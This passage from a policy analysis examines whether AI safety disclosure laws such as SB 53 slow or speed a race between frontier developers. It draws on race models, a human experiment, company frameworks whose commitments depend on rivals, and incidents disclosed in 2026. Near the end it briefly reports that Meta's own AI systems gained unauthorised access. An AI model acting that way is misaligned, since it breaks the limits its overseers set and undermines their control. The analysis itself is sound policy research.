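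Their model suggests a different problem with publishing safety practices. In the two-team example with *e* = 0.5, a leader that published its safety level of 0.4 would lose nothing, since the laggard can't gain by undercutting it. A more conscientious leader that published a level of 0.6 would reveal exactly how far the laggard had to cut its own precautions to win. Real safety documents are much less precise, and many safety measures don't slow a developer. Still, a company that publicly commits to a long testing period tells its rivals how much time they have.

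*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people respond to a rival's safety choices. The researchers paired 338 people, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a race. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

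Players copied each other. If a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen safely, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing unsafely in the next round by about 80 percent. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead. Seeing a careful opponent therefore made players more careful, but they took more risks when they saw themselves falling behind.

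But the experiment is weak evidence about disclosure laws. These results come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their pre-registered hypotheses about the level of risk and players' attitudes to it were not supported. All players could see their opponent's choices, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have behaved without that information. A player's setback also harmed only that player, unlike a catastrophe that harms every company.

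### Progress that rivals cannot see

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once and can't react to what others do. Real companies can react, and this can reverse the conclusion about knowledge of capability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the best AI model gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

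When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, each prefers to keep pace with safety research, and a permanent race is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. In one example of this intermediate case, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing too. It would gain by slowing only if the rival then slowed too.

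Each firm also has to know whether the other is keeping to the slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model internally and releasing it, during which the rival can't see the progress. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly races can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. With a delay of one month, the lead is only two weeks. In the middle range, both firms can sustain the slower pace only if the delay is short enough.

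A related problem arises when a company stops altogether. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, a rival notices that a firm has stopped only after a random delay. If that delay averages two months, a firm that stops can expect its rival to keep advancing for two months before it might respond. Prompt and credible disclosure would reduce the progress the rival makes in the meantime.

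This is an argument for revealing internal capability, which current laws hardly require. SB 53's summaries of internal-use risk go to the state in confidence, so they can't assure one developer that another has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside each company, such as METR, could track internal progress. The reports on AI-run research proposed in RAISE Act 2.0 and Trahan's outline would come closer to the disclosure the model supports, if rivals could see them.

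Even complete openness would not guarantee that firms avoid a race. If the firms think the risk is low, they race however short the delay is. In the version with delayed release, a race is possible at every level of risk, because a firm that expects its rival to race may do the same.

### Whether disclosure changes the prize

A company may also race because arriving first is profitable. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the racing this explains. He models three labs during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's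 chance of winning it.

Gan calculates how much a one-month delay must reduce the accumulated risk of catastrophe before a lab will accept it. If a single rule set the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, the labs would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, because future profits lose that much of their value when they arrive a month later. A lab that races counts only a third of the risk it creates, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. Competition for the prize adds 7.5 points, so a racing lab accepts the delay only if it cuts the accumulated risk by about 8.3 points.

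| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Arriving early doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91 percent of the 69-point reduction that a common rule achieves. If labs first had to count all the risk they create, removing the contest would account for only 39 percent of that reduction. The average across the two orders is 65 percent, but it falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25 percent instead of 75 percent.

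If the contest drives most of the racing, a law that makes labs describe their safety work can change little, because the reward for arriving first stays the same. Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Even if every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would respond by raising the share devoted to capability from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited the labs' speed.

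Exposing one careless company, or encouraging one careful company, wouldn't achieve much. When one lab slows to the pace a common rule would set, its two rivals cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and risk falls 27 percent as much as it would if the rule applied to all three.

Gan's figures come from a scenario, and he doesn't present them as estimates. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest therefore looks strong partly because he needed a strong one to explain the speed he had assumed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest reproduces that speed.

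Disclosure could still matter if customers read safety reports and avoided careless companies, because a head start might then be worth less. In Gan's main case, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. If arriving early matters half as much in the model, it multiplies those odds by only 1.6, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 26 percentage points. That would be a large benefit from a disclosure law, but customers would have to care about the reports far more than they visibly have so far.

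In Gan's model, the race would stop if every lab published all its capability findings at once, because none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is compatible with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams learn that a rival is close but not how it got there. But Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the findings. Full disclosure would therefore do the most to slow American developers, but it would also reveal the most to Chinese ones.

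### The argument that a mandate levels the field

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that without such a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It reasoned that if everyone has to disclose, companies can compete without becoming more secretive.

If publishing an unflattering test result costs a company $10 million in sales to rivals that publish nothing, each company has a reason to stay silent, even if all of them would rather be open. When every company must publish, customers can compare results across companies, and the more careful companies may even benefit.

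The fall in voluntary disclosure by the largest developers during 2025 fits Anthropic's argument. So does Bommasani and colleagues' finding that the industry had not settled on common norms for transparency, since without a norm no company can count on its rivals to publish. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, when most such measures were still voluntary. Competition evidently didn't stop these companies from describing their safety procedures, though some may have been keeping earlier promises or preparing for the laws. Publishing a framework also risks less embarrassment than publishing test results.

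Racing may be a cause of secrecy as well as a result of openness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between countries is likely to promote secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder. If companies behave the same way, disclosure is falling because they are racing, and a mandate could restore the public's information without making any of them slow down.

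SB 53 does more to equalize disclosure across companies than to equalize safety work, because each company writes its own commitments. A careful company is no longer at a disadvantage for being open, but it still loses the time its extra testing takes. It makes up for that loss only if people who read the disclosures reward it, or if embarrassment pushes less careful rivals to do more safety work.

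Greater openness could also intensify competition. Bommasani and colleagues count this among the benefits of transparency, because better-informed customers can make better choices. In Gan's model, however, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs and 75 percent with three. Transparency that helped another company reach the frontier would benefit customers but might also add a lab to the race. SB 53 probably helps newcomers too little to have this effect.

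### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Several developers have reserved the right to lower their safeguards if competitors don't match them. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to make one only if it judged that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Under its framework of the same month, Meta assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability counts for less once a rival's model offers it too.

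A mandated report gives a developer the evidence it needs to use one of these clauses if it shows that a rival's safeguards are weak, and removes the developer's excuse for weakening its own if the rival's are strong. With five developers, a single poor report could in principle give the other four grounds to weaken their safeguards. Without any reports, each might doubt that the others are careful and weaken its safeguards anyway, as the hypothetical firm did when it put its rival's chance of being careful at only 50 percent.

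Under a similar provision in its earlier policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, and would then press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

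That condition closely resembles the two-team example, in which the leader's safety level rises with its lead. It is the clearest sign that frontier developers think in the way Armstrong and colleagues assumed. The condition depends on how far behind the competitor is, so better public measurements of capability could either justify a pause or rule one out, while a competitor's safety report would make little difference.

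The revision took effect on 24 February, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did. SB 53 permits such revisions, but the timing alone doesn't show that the law caused this one, and competition explains it well enough. The episode is stronger evidence against the levelling argument than for the fear that disclosure speeds up a race, because Anthropic had the mandate it had asked for and still judged that it couldn't stop alone.

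### Whether the 2026 disclosures slowed other companies

The incidents companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 offer a rough test of the slowing mechanism. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

This is the best available example of one company's disclosure slowing another. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and the cases it found led to the pause. But Anthropic might have found these incidents eventually anyway, and the pause covered only part of its work. The company released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, the day after the post, according to 9to5Mac.

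Meta also delayed a model. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Meta had found unauthorised access by its own systems, so it had reason to be careful whatever its rivals disclosed.

Company leaders' public positions changed more than their companies' observable speed. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 people in the field signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the means to slow down. These statements may give each company some assurance that the others would accept a slower pace, but they are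 not binding, and the accord that followed at the end of September sets no limit on speed.

Evidence that the disclosures made anyone speed up is hard to find. A company could have treated OpenAI's pauses as a chance to overtake it, but it was unlikely to say so, and launch dates reflect decisions made months earlier. The incident reports mainly revealed a kind of failure that rivals could look for in their own systems, which gave them a reason to check before continuing. The reports contained little about how close each company was to the next advance.

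A confidential report under SB 53 would not have led to the same events, because Anthropic would have learned nothing from it in July. The state's first anonymised summary is due more than five months after OpenAI's announcement, and it need not describe a failure in enough detail for another developer to search for it. A regulator could get much of the benefit by sending other developers a short technical warning within days, without naming the company involved.
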